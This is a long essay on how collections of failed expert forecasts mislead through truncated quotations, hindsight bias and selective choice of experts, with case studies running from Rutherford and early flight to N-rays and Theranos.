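- *The Times* of 12 September, in the text given in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, had Rutherford say that "in these processes" physicists might obtain much more energy than the proton supplied, but could not expect to gain energy on average. He called the method "very poor and inefficient" and said that people who hoped to get power by transforming atoms were talking moonshine.
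- Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes* cites the same day's *Times* for a different wording, which mentions neither protons nor averages.
- Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version in which Rutherford rules out using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".
- A news agency cable to New Zealand dropped all these conditions. As printed in Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), it reported that experiments had "proved to be moonshine" the hopes of releasing energy by splitting atoms. The same cable appeared in Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) under the heading "A theory exploded".

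The "processes" were experiments of a kind that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had first carried out in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. They fired accelerated protons at lithium and split some of the nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electron volts of energy, but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, as Rutherford explained in a 1936 lecture. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters would have put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. Rutherford was right about this method, and Backreaction compares it to making antimatter at the CERN laboratory for use as fuel.

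Rutherford's remark was true in 1933 in the version that includes the words about present means and present knowledge. The broad final clause in *The Times* was false, because physicists started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. Collections usually print only that clause, so the quotation belongs with those cut short. Rutherford still deserves some criticism because, according to Badash and colleagues, he believed that the nucleus would continue to absorb more energy than it released.

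Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and was annoyed that an expert had declared something impossible. As he later told it, he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how it might be done. If some element split when hit by a neutron and gave off two neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, starting a chain reaction. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them as they repel protons. Writers often date this idea to 12 September, the morning of the *Times* report, though historians dispute the exact timing. That date is why the story is so popular and why Russell could use it as a warning.

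Szilard could not yet answer Rutherford, because he knew of no element that behaved as his idea required. In the patent he applied for in 1934, he described a chain in which carbon and beryllium would exchange single neutrons and heavier neutral particles that nobody had detected. He also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but that reaction uses up energy. An early draft named uranium and thorium as possible materials, but he removed the passage. He still needed fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in December 1938. Szilard saw what it meant sooner than most because he had been thinking about chain reactions for five years.

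### What Rutherford thought in private

Historians disagree about whether Rutherford believed what he said. According to Backreaction, John Jenkin argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible new weapon and deliberately played down atomic energy to delay it. Some evidence fits Jenkin's account. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he approached Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey took the suggestion seriously, though Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether it was more than idle talk. They suggest that Rutherford made the moonshine remark because wild speculation irritated him.

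Two other statements by Rutherford count against Jenkin. Rutherford once wrote to an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that atomic disintegration was no cause for alarm and that he slept soundly at night. He had no obvious reason to mislead a friend in private, although this was well before the discovery of the neutron. In the 1936 lecture, he said that neutrons had opened up "new possibilities", if only someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy. He would hardly have pointed in public to the most promising route if he were trying to hide the prospect of atomic energy. If Jenkin is nevertheless right, Rutherford was misleading people rather than making a mistake, and the remark should not appear in a collection of failed forecasts.

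### Selection for irony

Rutherford commented on atomic energy many times over thirty years. In a 1904 textbook he wrote that if anyone learned to control how fast radioactive elements decay, a small quantity of matter would yield an enormous amount of energy. In 1914 he said that controlling the rate of decay did not "at present seem at all promising". Collections omit these statements and print the one from 1933, which is short and absolute and came just before Szilard's idea.

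Compilers make the same choice between speakers. After the Leicester speech, an American news agency asked other scientists for their views. Isidor Rabi and two chemists agreed with Rutherford. The physicist H. H. Sheldon refused to believe that the discovery of new principles had ended, and Ernest Lawrence, though unsure of success, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau gave perhaps the best answer, though it is too careful to be funny. He thought atomic energy looked like fiction as long as physicists used charged particles, but he correctly expected that a reaction started by neutrons and releasing more of them would solve the problem.

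Even a blunt dismissal may conceal an estimate. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Szilard took the idea of a chain reaction to Rabi, who asked Enrico Fermi about it. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility, and when pressed again, he put the chance at 10%. Someone compiling failed forecasts would print "Nuts!" and leave out the 10%. The omission matters because a person who gives ten different ideas a 10% chance each should expect one of them to work.

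This kind of selection makes experts look more confident than they were. Suppose that a hundred physicists doubted atomic energy in 1933. Ten said it would never come, and ninety gave it a 10% chance. If the collection prints only the first ten, a reader will think that physicists had ruled it out, although most of them had not.

Readers also have a reason to prefer the blunt versions. O'Toole notes that people enjoy quotations showing that the great have "feet of clay". Snopes adds that such blunders comfort people by suggesting that the famous succeeded through luck. That may be why stories about an obscure patent examiner became stories about the head of the Patent Office.

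### Judging a forecast after the event

A forecast quoted fully and accurately can still look more foolish than it was, because the reader knows what happened. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in experiments published in 1975. He gave students a short background to an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result, and told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had occurred. He then asked all five groups how likely each outcome had been, given the background.

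Students who had not heard a result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. The four reports contradicted one another, so clues in the background that pointed to the true result cannot explain the increase. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or as other students who did not know it would answer. They still gave the reported outcome too high a chance, so deciding to ignore what happened is not enough to remove its influence.

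Someone who reads Rutherford's remark today knows about reactors and bombs, so Szilard's idea looks like the obvious next step. A sensible physicist could have read Szilard's patent in 1934 and put it aside, since it relied on undetected particles and named no fuel that would work. A fairer test is what people with the same evidence thought at the time. By that test, Rutherford's doubts were reasonable, because other good physicists shared them, but his certainty was less reasonable, because Lawrence and Sheldon would not rule out atomic energy.

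Hindsight bias does not excuse every mistake. Badash and colleagues point out that physicists in the 1930s could have worked out from existing measurements that splitting heavy nuclei would release energy. Nobody seems to have speculated about it. That was a failure of imagination, which the optimists shared.

### The blunders that remain

Defenders of these collections can rightly say that plenty of genuine blunders remain after the bad quotations are removed. One documented example comes from Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate who led the California Institute of Technology. Angry at talk of dangerous atomic energy, he confidently wrote that man was "powerless to do any titanic physical damage". His reason was that the heavy elements that would release energy when they broke up made up less than 1% of all matter, and he thought most of the others were already as stable as they could be. Badash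 and colleagues reply that he overlooked fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and that even 1% of the earth's crust is a very large amount of material.

The false quotations also do not show that most entries in *The Experts Speak* are false. Researchers investigated the quotations attributed to Duell, Watson, Gates and Olsen because those quotations were famous and looked suspicious, so these four are a selected sample too. Estimating the share of false entries would require tracing a random sample of entries from the book.

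If someone checked every quotation in the book and had to discard half of its two thousand entries, the remaining thousand would still show only that experts can be confident and wrong, which the Millikan example shows by itself. Checking quotations does not add the correct forecasts that the compilers left out.

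## Checking who was counted as an expert

A genuine quotation can still come from someone who knew little about the subject. Compilers choose their experts after the event, so being famous is often enough to count as one, and readers never learn what better-informed people thought at the time.

A reader can check whether a speaker should count as an expert by imagining a neutral person choosing a panel, on the date of the statement, to answer that particular question. Would that person have picked the speaker, and who else would have been on the panel? The choice has to rest on what people had done by that date. Otherwise hindsight bias will lead the reader to pick whoever turned out to be right.

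Powered flight before the Wright brothers' success in December 1903 is a good test case. According to *Historical Perspective*, an article on a website about the Bessler wheel, sensible people in 1900 knew that humans could not fly in machines heavier than air. The Bessler wheel was an eighteenth-century machine that supposedly turned forever without fuel, so the example suggests to visitors that people who call perpetual motion impossible are wrong too.

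### Two famous doubters

Lord Kelvin, a famous nineteenth-century physicist, supposedly said that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. The University of St Andrews attributes the line to him and dates it to 1895, but according to Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes*, it has no known source in those words. Kelvin did send a three-sentence letter on 8 December 1896 to B. F. S. Baden-Powell, who had invited him to join the Aeronautical Society. He wrote that Baden-Powell's work with kites had greatly interested him, but added, without giving reasons, that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected no good results from the trials he had heard of.

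A neutral person might still have considered Kelvin for the panel. He knew a great deal about mechanics and had seen a flying machine. The Spectator's *Aerial Carriages* (1894) describes him attending a trial of Hiram Maxim's steam-driven machine. The machine ran along rails at sixty miles an hour, lifted off after 900 feet and broke loose from a second set of rails meant to hold it down. Kelvin and another leading physicist, Lord Rayleigh, complimented Maxim but gave no opinion on the machine's practical value.

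Kelvin's later remarks are harder to summarise. Users of an internet forum collected some of them in *What was the context of Lord Kelvin's infamous statement about flying machines?* In 1902 he told reporters in New York that airships (steerable balloons) could never have any commercial value. He also said that someone would no doubt invent a flying machine without a balloon, but not for a long time. But one forum user took another interview to mean that Kelvin thought such machines would never be practicable.

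The astronomer Simon Newcomb, unlike Kelvin, explained his doubts at length. In his September 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?*, he declined to give a plain yes or no. He wrote that if he said no, people would show him the names of philosophers who had declared things impossible that later happened. He then argued that a machine able to carry one person would need "some new metal or some new force", and that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's work and carry nothing heavier than an insect. Compilers later included Newcomb in their collections of failed forecasts.

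His main argument was that a flying machine above a certain size cannot lift itself. If a builder doubles every dimension, the weight increases eightfold but the wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. This law is correct, but it applies only to machines of the same design. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could change the design, for example by joining many small machines together. Newcomb (1906), in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, accepted this as "quite true" but asked how anyone would combine their forces.

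The law also doesn't specify the limit, which has to be found by experiment. Maxim's machine weighed 8,000 pounds and, by The Spectator's account, could lift 10,000 at sixty miles an hour. Maxim, an engineer, had therefore shown that a machine that heavy could lift itself, seven years before Newcomb predicted one that could carry an insect. Newcomb mentioned Maxim's experiment in the later essay, but took the fact that Maxim had not followed it up as a sign that the remaining difficulties were insurmountable.

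One of those difficulties was landing. Newcomb asked how a pilot who stayed up only by moving fast could ever stop, and doubted that any inventor had worked out a solution even on paper. Otto Lilienthal had already spent years gliding and landing near Berlin. *The Problem of Manflight* (1894), a ten-cent pamphlet by Means, showed one of his flights on its cover, drawn from a photograph. Newcomb had reason to worry, since Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896 and a powered machine would be heavier and faster than a glider. But a specialist would have started from what glider pilots already did.

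Newcomb ended the essay by saying it was proved, as completely as any physical fact could be, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Collections tend to leave out the qualifier "known". They also leave out his forecast that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than birds. Today in Science History lists that forecast as coming from an October 1903 article.

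The two doubters disagreed about which kind of aircraft had a future. Newcomb thought the airship was the better prospect for air travel with existing knowledge, while Kelvin told the New York reporters that the airship was "a delusion and a snare" and that heavier-than-air machines would come eventually. The claim that "experts said flight was impossible" leaves out this disagreement.

### The people working on flight

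Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, would have been an obvious choice for the panel. He was an astronomer like Newcomb, but he had also built unpiloted steam-driven models and flown them in 1896. In an article reprinted by the Library of America (2013), he wrote that he had finished his own part of the work, "the demonstration of the practicability of mechanical flight", and that the "great universal highway overhead" would soon open. In 1894 he had guessed that flying machines would be among the world's practical inventions within ten years. His full-sized machine failed in 1903, and Newcomb began his essay with that failure.

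Octave Chanute, an engineer, tested full-sized gliders with a person aboard. In *Chanute Experiments*, he described several ways to make the wings shift automatically to restore the machine's balance, and thought that two of them would probably succeed. He had watched gliders in the wind and was working on balance, while Newcomb worried mostly about weight and landing. In *The Popular Science Monthly* (1904), Chanute wrote of "dawnings of two possible solutions" to the problem of air travel. The article appeared three months after the Wrights' first powered flights, before people understood their importance, so it is only rough evidence of what he thought earlier.

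Baden-Powell would also have qualified as an expert. The University of Houston describes a system of four kites that lifted him as high as 300 feet in a basket chair. Kelvin's letter did not discourage him. He became president of the Aeronautical Society in 1900, according to Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*.

These men thought flight was practicable, or at least worth years of work, but specialists could still be badly wrong about when it would come. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* includes a 1908 speech in which Wilbur Wright admitted telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, two years before the brothers flew. Wright had worked on the question, so his forecast is a better example of a specialist's mistake than Kelvin's letter. But he was wrong about the date, and he kept building gliders. A neutral person choosing the panel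 in 1901 might never have heard of him.

Most of the people known for working on flight thought it could be done, though they disagreed about how and when, so "experts said flight was impossible" is inaccurate if "experts" means specialists. Eminent scientists in general may have been more doubtful. Kelvin and Newcomb were, but two quotations can't show that their views were typical.

### Why enthusiasts can't fill the panel

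This use of the test has a serious weakness because it introduces another selection effect. People who believe that a machine is impossible rarely spend years trying to build it, so the people working on flight were bound to be more hopeful than others who understood the mechanics. Counting only the builders as experts favours optimistic forecasts over dismissals, and it would do so even for an impossible device such as a perpetual motion machine.

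A fair panel therefore needs people who know the relevant science and the latest results but whose careers don't depend on the answer being yes. Rayleigh would have been a good choice for flight. He was about as eminent as Kelvin, and in 1900 he gave a lecture in Manchester on how to calculate the forces of air on a tilted plane, according to the bookseller Richard Ford Manuscripts. He could have examined Maxim's measured lift, Langley's models and Lilienthal's glides and judged how much remained to be done. The builders of perpetual motion machines had no comparable results to show a sceptical physicist.

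Membership lists and journals can help a researcher choose the panel without being influenced by the outcome. For flight, the researcher could list everyone who wrote about heavier-than-air machines in engineering journals or Baden-Powell's *Aeronautical Journal* before December 1903, and record what each expected. Until someone does that, the claim that most specialists were hopeful rests on a few well-known names and is provisional.

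### Decca and the Beatles

The record company Decca turned down the Beatles early in 1962. Its senior talent scout, Dick Rowe, supposedly told their manager, Brian Epstein, that guitar groups were on their way out. The Independent's *The man who rejected the Beatles* traces the remark to Epstein's 1964 autobiography and notes that Rowe denied it until his death. Time prints a different version of the remark. Thompson (2012), in *The Beatles wait, January 1962*, calls the story a legend that some people tell about Rowe and others about his junior colleague Mike Smith.

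Rowe and Smith easily pass the panel test, since choosing groups was their job. Other record companies would have belonged on the panel too, and according to Far Out's *The record labels that turned down The Beatles*, several of them also rejected the group. So most of the specialists were wrong about the group's prospects. But they were making a routine business decision, and it is much less clear that any of them made a confident forecast.

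Smith ran the audition on New Year's Day. Thompson describes it as an ordinary "artist test" in which the Beatles played fifteen songs, mostly chosen by Epstein, and fell short of their best. George Martin, who later produced their records for another company, told the historian Mark Lewisohn that he would have turned them down too, based on the audition recordings. Brian Poole and the Tremeloes auditioned the same afternoon. According to West Hampstead Life's *It was 56 years ago today, Decca said the Beatles couldn’t play*, Smith wanted to sign both groups, but Rowe allowed him only one, so he chose the Tremeloes, who had played better and lived much closer to London.

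The Tremeloes were a guitar group as well, so a belief that such groups were finished cannot explain the choice. Rowe's own account suggests that he needed little persuading. *See No Future* quotes him as saying of the Beatles that if Decca had been sure of selling 3,000 copies, it would have had to record them, whatever sort of group they were. Epstein had promised Decca's sales division that he would buy 3,000 copies himself, but nobody told Rowe.

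Even very good talent scouts will produce rejections like this one. Suppose a record company auditions 200 groups a year and has room for ten, and two of the 200 will become stars. A scout who picks at random will sign about one future star every ten years. A brilliant scout, whose choices are ten times as likely as average to succeed, will sign about one a year and still turn away the other. After ten years, a compiler could list about ten famous groups that the brilliant scout rejected.

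Similarly, in publishing, one book can supply many of the entries in a collection. The Independent mentions fifteen publishers who rejected the first Harry Potter novel, which makes fifteen mistakes about a single manuscript.

### People remembered as seers

Compilers can make the same expert look prophetic or foolish by choosing one forecast after the outcome is known. During his 1902 visit to America, Kelvin also wrote that windmills would supply the world's future power. A compiler could make him look prophetic by printing that forecast beside a photograph of a modern wind farm and leaving out what he said about airships.

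The journalist Dan Gardner found a similar omission in *Foreign Policy* magazine's list of the top hundred global thinkers of 2010. As Gardner, in *Big Thinkers Often Make Big Mistakes*, points out, the editors praised several people for foreseeing events such as the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crash, but did not mention their failed forecasts:

- Richard Clarke, a former counterterrorism official, had written in 2005 of a coming half-decade of catastrophic terrorism.
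- The economist Nouriel Roubini had made many bad calls on recessions, shares and commodities.
- The historian Niall Ferguson had confidently expected the crash to cause a worldwide surge in political violence, which had not appeared two years later.

Gardner's examples show that the magazine's praise was one-sided. He then adds failed forecasts by other economists and concludes that "Experts never learn". His own collection cannot support such a broad conclusion, although his books also draw on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's much fuller records of expert forecasts.

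Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that people who correctly predict an extreme event may be worse forecasters than those who miss it. They derived this from a mathematical model and found that two laboratory experiments and professional forecasters' answers to a *Wall Street Journal* survey were consistent with it. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to the signals they receive are more likely to predict extremes, and so more likely to be right when one occurs.

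Suppose, for example, that a market's yearly growth follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10 percentage points. Each forecaster sees an indicator equal to the true growth plus random noise with the same standard deviation. On average, half of any reading is noise, so careful forecasters predict half of what the indicator shows, while rash forecasters predict all of it. The careful ones are typically wrong by about 7 points and the rash ones by 10.

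Suppose that growth reaches 20% one year. A rash forecaster had an even chance of predicting 20% or more, because the noise was as likely to raise the reading as to lower it. A careful forecaster would have needed a reading of at least 40% to predict that, and had only about a 2% chance of getting one. If the two kinds are equally common, about 96% of the people who predicted the boom are rash. Yet over many years, fewer than one in five of the rash forecasters' predictions of such a boom come true.

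The example assumes that everyone has equally good information. Someone with a much more reliable indicator would also make bold forecasts, and most of those forecasts would be right. Telling a well-informed forecaster from a rash one therefore requires looking at their other bold forecasts, because a single success could come from either.

The survey evidence is weaker than the theory. A critic at Daily Speculations, an investors' blog, complained that the data covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and wondered whether the researchers had chosen the starting date selectively or discarded negative results. The critic gave no evidence that they had, but three years is a short time to judge predictions of rare events.

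A run of later successes is not always better evidence of competence. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) observed that a firm that has one lucky year starts the next with an advantage. The same may be true of forecasters, since fame for one prediction brings better access to information and more chances to make others. *Underdogs and One-Hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2023) develops this point in a model where past success raises the chance of further success, which changes how much evidence of competence each new success provides.

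### When people listen to the wrong expert

Someone could object that the panel test ignores whom newspapers and governments consult in practice. They often ask whoever is famous rather than an ideal panel, so the mistakes of famous outsiders can do harm even if specialists knew better.

There is good evidence that people listened to Kelvin and Newcomb. A Utah newspaper summarised Newcomb's pessimistic essay in *The Prospects for Flying*. In 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* described him in retrospect as an authority "quoted the world over". An American newspaper that printed Kelvin (1902), in *Startling Prediction of the World's Greatest Living Scientist*, admitted that readers would have almost ridiculed his windmill forecast if it had come from "a less famous source". A National Academies biography describes Kelvin as politically unsophisticated, but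 with a reputation that guaranteed him a hearing.

The objection justifies a warning about borrowed authority, the trust people give someone on one subject because of achievements in another. For that purpose, Cerf and Navasky were entitled to count anyone the public took for an expert. But the warning isn't evidence of how often specialists are wrong. If a writer uses fame to decide whose mistakes to collect, the collection gives no grounds for dismissing people who have spent years on a question.

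An expert on one question may be trusted on another only because of their reputation. Kelvin was known partly for his work on the Atlantic telegraph cable. In the month when he dismissed airships, he also told scientists in New York that wireless telegraphy across the oceans would soon succeed, as The Spectator (1902) reported, and he was right. That April the New Zealand government received his opinion that wireless could link Honolulu with Fanning Island, about a thousand miles away. According to the Auckland Star's *Wireless Telegraphy* (1902), a cable would have cost £200,000, compared with a few hundred pounds for wireless equipment. Although Kelvin was speaking about his own field this time, the minister, Sir Joseph Ward, decided to wait and see whether wireless could work reliably over that distance.

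## Finding the dismissals that were right

Newspapers printed Kelvin's doubts about flight because he was famous. When an examiner correctly turned down a useless machine, often only the inventor heard about it. But some institutions, as part of their work, recorded what people sent them and the verdicts they gave. Their minutes and files can supply many of the correct dismissals that a collection leaves out. They are also close to a sampling frame, as an old chemistry dictionary would be for theories.

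### Three hundred squared circles

Squaring a circle means constructing a square of exactly the same area using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. A circle of radius 1 has an area of π, so the square's side must be exactly √π. In the eighteenth century, many people in France believed they had done this and sent their solutions to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris for approval.

For *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l’Académie* (2005), Jacob studied the Academy's minutes, reports and manuscripts. The Academy received more than 300 memoirs on squaring the circle between 1686 and 1775. Jacob identified about 150 authors, including priests, soldiers, a lawyer and a valet, and listed about 150 reports by the academicians who examined their work.

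The examiners could reject a solution without knowing whether the problem could be solved, because each solution implied a value for π that they could check. In 1751 François Nicole took four pages to refute a fraction that a man named Clerget offered as the exact value, and which was correct to seven decimal places. Nicole calculated the perimeter of a polygon with 24,576 sides drawn around a circle. That perimeter must be longer than the circle's circumference, but Clerget's fraction made the circumference longer, so the fraction had to be wrong. Clerget replied that Nicole was both judge and party to the dispute.

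Rejecting each proposed solution is different from predicting that nobody will ever find one. The Academy came close to making that prediction in 1701, when it wrote that geometers would long ago have declared the problem impossible if they dared to judge by strong likelihood without absolute proof. It was careful to state both that mathematicians thought a solution very likely impossible and that they had not proved it.

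On 3 May 1775 the Academy voted to stop accepting or examining memoirs on squaring the circle. A paper by the valet, Dufé de la Frainaye, prompted the vote. It put π at 256/81, or about 3.16, and defined the square root of a quantity as one eighth of it. According to Jacob, the ban also covered perpetual motion and the trisection of the angle, dividing any angle into three equal parts with compass and straightedge. The Academy explained that in seventy years it had found correcting circle-squarers useless, and that many of them wrongly believed a large prize awaited them. It also cited partial results by James Gregory and Isaac Newton.

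Nobody had yet proved that squaring the circle was impossible. Johann Lambert had shown in 1768 that π is not a fraction, but Jacob notes that his work attracted little attention. Nor did it prove the construction impossible, since the square root of 2 is not a fraction either, and anyone can construct it as the diagonal of a unit square. Every length that a ruler and compass can produce from a unit length is the solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In 1882, Ferdinand Lindemann proved that π is not the solution of any such equation, which implies that √π isn't either. His proof that the dismissal was right came 181 years after the Academy's opinion and 107 years after the ban.

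Critics of the ban sounded much like people who quote failed forecasts today. One circle-squarer, Vausenville, called the ban an act of despotism that held back the sciences, and in 1779 he sued three academicians for 150,000 livres. If someone had later squared the circle, collections of failed forecasts would surely include the 1775 vote along with Kelvin's letter.

The Academy's records have gaps. It never entered some memoirs in its minutes, and in 1754 a third of the papers it "forgot" to deal with were about squaring the circle. Some academicians took more care than others. After writing six reports on memoirs by a monk who kept repeating the same mistake, Jean d'Alembert gave circle-squarers very little time. On one paper he simply wrote that it was worthless. Edme Jeaurat, who handled nearly all the circle-squaring papers for more than ten years, explained the difficulty of the problem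 to their authors. Both men's verdicts were right, but a correct dismissal is weaker evidence of good judgement if the examiner barely read the proposal.

The ban made the record worse, because an institution that refuses to look at a subject stops collecting evidence that could show it was wrong. We know from Lindemann's proof that the Academy did not throw away a correct solution, but most dismissals have no such proof to support them.

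### Perpetual motion

Patent offices kept similar records. Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion* (1911) reports that the British Patent Office received 575 applications for perpetual motion machines between 1855 and 1903, about twelve a year. A patent did not mean that a machine worked. According to American Heritage's *Why Won't They Work?* (2026), Britain granted its first patent for perpetual motion in 1635, and the United States had granted about ten by 1836.

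The usual design was a wheel with weights that hung further from the centre on the falling side than on the rising side. The second Marquis of Worcester described one in the seventeenth century, with forty weights of fifty pounds each. Such a wheel can't keep itself turning, even though each weight has more leverage on the falling side. After one full turn every weight is back where it started, so the energy it gained by falling equals the energy needed to lift it again. The wheel gains no net energy from gravity and loses some to friction, so it slows down. Rearranging the weights can't change this, because the argument doesn't depend on where they hang.

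This is an application of the law of conservation of energy, which James Joule and others put forward around 1850. A second law rules out a subtler machine that would run by turning all the heat it receives into work, because, as Seymore (2011) explains, some of that heat must always escape to the surroundings. The Academy stopped examining perpetual motion about 75 years before Joule's work, so here too the dismissal came before the best reason for it.

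The US Patent Office eventually added a test for perpetual motion machines. Scientific American's *The Inventor's Department* (1911) quotes its new ruling that such devices are "physical impossibilities", and that an inventor could rebut this only by exhibiting a working model. Applicants had a year to supply one. A century later, USPTO's *Models, Exhibits, Specimens* (2012), part of the office's manual for examiners, still named perpetual motion as the exception to the rule that inventors do not ordinarily need a model. This is a good way to dismiss a claim because applicants know exactly what would change the examiner's mind.

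Counts of perpetual motion patent applications are probably too low. An 1891 newspaper report, transcribed in Kook Science's *Perpetual Motion/Patents*, put the American figure at two or three a month, but the patent office had begun turning such inventors away, and some of them avoided the words "perpetual motion" by applying for a patent on a "motor". The report also describes a New York lawyer who swore that he had seen his client's machine run for days while driving a cider press. The client later confessed that the power source was hidden in the press.

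### Two sorts of cranks

The same transcriptions include a July 1890 article from the *Helena Independent*, a Montana newspaper, headlined "Two sorts of cranks". The rest of the headline identified them as flying machine lunatics and perpetual motion maniacs who were making life a burden to Patent Office staff in Washington. The headline was badly wrong about the first group, since the Wrights flew thirteen years later, but right about the second. A compiler of failed forecasts would keep only the part about flying machines.

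Anyone who dismissed the flying machine described in the article was right about that machine, even if they were wrong about flight. It was a cigar-shaped aluminium tank thirty feet long. Its inventor, who had just died, had planned to pump out the air so that the tank would float and carry 400 pounds. Air weighs about 1.2 ounces per cubic foot, so even if the aluminium weighed nothing, the tank would have had to displace more than 5,000 cubic feet to lift that load. At thirty feet long, it would have needed to be about eighteen feet across in the middle, and the air outside would have pressed on every square foot of it with a force of about a ton. Nobody has yet built a vacuum airship that can carry a passenger.

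A well-known patent lawyer quoted in the article also objected to putting flight in the same category as perpetual motion. He was right about that, though he also thought the vacuum tank was feasible. The article therefore shows that a newspaper treated the two ideas alike in 1890, not that experts did. The newspaper probably did so after talking to the model-makers who had to deal with both kinds of inventor.

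There is better evidence that officials sometimes mistook serious inventors for cranks. The Wrights applied for a patent in March 1903, and according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the Patent Office rejected the application partly because it thought the device obviously could not work as intended. The office also objected to their drawings and description. In January 1905, more than a year after their first flights, the brothers offered their machine to the government. *The First Airplane Offer* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) recounts that the War Department took their letter for another one from a crank. Officials' habit of suspicion kept them from wasting time on perpetual motion but also delayed their getting the aeroplane, and a fair judgment of the habit has to count both results.

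### Rays that only some people saw

Experts can also be right to deny that something exists. In the spring of 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after Nancy, the city where he worked. He said the rays very slightly brightened a small spark or a phosphorescent screen. Within months many other scientists, most of them French, reported seeing the effect. One colleague reported that frogs, rabbits and the human brain gave off the rays.

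Physicists had published nearly 300 articles on N-rays by 1906, according to MIT Libraries' *Year 44*. Blondlot wrote 23 of them by that account, or 26 according to *September 1904*, an American Physical Society history column. Many leading physicists outside France repeated his experiments and saw nothing. Blondlot's supporters answered that these physicists' eyes were not sensitive enough.

In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood, who had also failed to detect the rays, visited the laboratory in Nancy. Penny (1991), in *The Blondlot Bombshell*, describes what he did there:

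- Wood blocked the rays with his hand at moments of his own choosing and asked the others to say when the light changed. They never got it right.
- In a dark room, Blondlot measured how an aluminium prism spread the rays into four beams. Wood secretly removed the prism, and Blondlot got the same measurements as usual.
- Wood offered to turn the prism so that the observers could say which way it was bending the rays. They tried three times, failed each time and blamed fatigue.
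- An assistant said he could see the hands of a dim clock when someone held a steel file, supposedly a source of N-rays, near his eyes. Wood swapped the file for a wooden ruler, and the assistant still saw them, although wood was supposed to give off no N-rays.

*Nature* printed Wood's account on 29 September, and within months almost nobody outside France believed in the rays. Support faded in France too, as physicists there tried tests like Wood's. In 1906 Blondlot refused to take part in an experiment designed to settle the question.

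People usually tell the story of N-rays as a warning about how scientists deceive themselves. Blondlot was a distinguished specialist in electromagnetic radiation, so he would certainly pass the panel test, and a compiler who scores him and his supporters will record an expert failure, because the rays didn't exist. But the physicists who saw nothing were experts too, and a compiler who scores them will record a correct dismissal, reached about eighteen months after the first announcement. Compilers therefore have to decide in advance whose statements to count.

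Counting papers would not settle the matter, because of publication bias. In early 1904, a reader who counted papers might have concluded that most physicists believed in N-rays, when many had tried the experiment and given up without publishing.

### The doubts about Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2014 investors valued it at about nine billion dollars. In early 2015 John Ioannidis, the researcher who had counted how many famous medical studies failed, pointed out in a medical journal that the company had published almost nothing other scientists could check. A few months later Eleftherios Diamandis, who ran a hospital laboratory in Toronto, argued in a journal for laboratory specialists that the company's claims were exaggerated.

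One difficulty was the small amount of blood. If a laboratory divides a 50-microlitre drop among a hundred tests, each gets half a microlitre, which may contain too little of a rare substance to measure reliably. Blood squeezed from a finger also contains fluid from the surrounding tissue, which can change the results.

In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos was running most of its tests on ordinary machines from other manufacturers. The following year Theranos voided two years of results from its own device. The company closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

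The two scientists were careful to claim only that this company had not shown it could do such tests, not that nobody ever could. Their doubts are easy to find because the company collapsed in a famous scandal. Laboratory scientists must also have doubted companies that later kept their promises, but nobody has kept a list of those doubts. So the Theranos case shows that specialists sometimes spot an empty promise early, but not how often they do.

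### Why "never" cannot come true

Even a perfect archive leaves the problem of one-way resolution, which is that an event can refute a "never" claim but no date can confirm it. Suppose someone had said in 1890 that nobody would ever build a vacuum airship able to carry a passenger. An inventor could have proved this wrong in any year since, but nobody could have declared it right, because the airship might still appear the year after.

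A list of settled cases will therefore fill with failures, even if its compiler is fair. If events have overturned ten out of a hundred such dismissals, the other ninety are still open, so a compiler who waits for a clear result before including a case will list ten failures and no successes.

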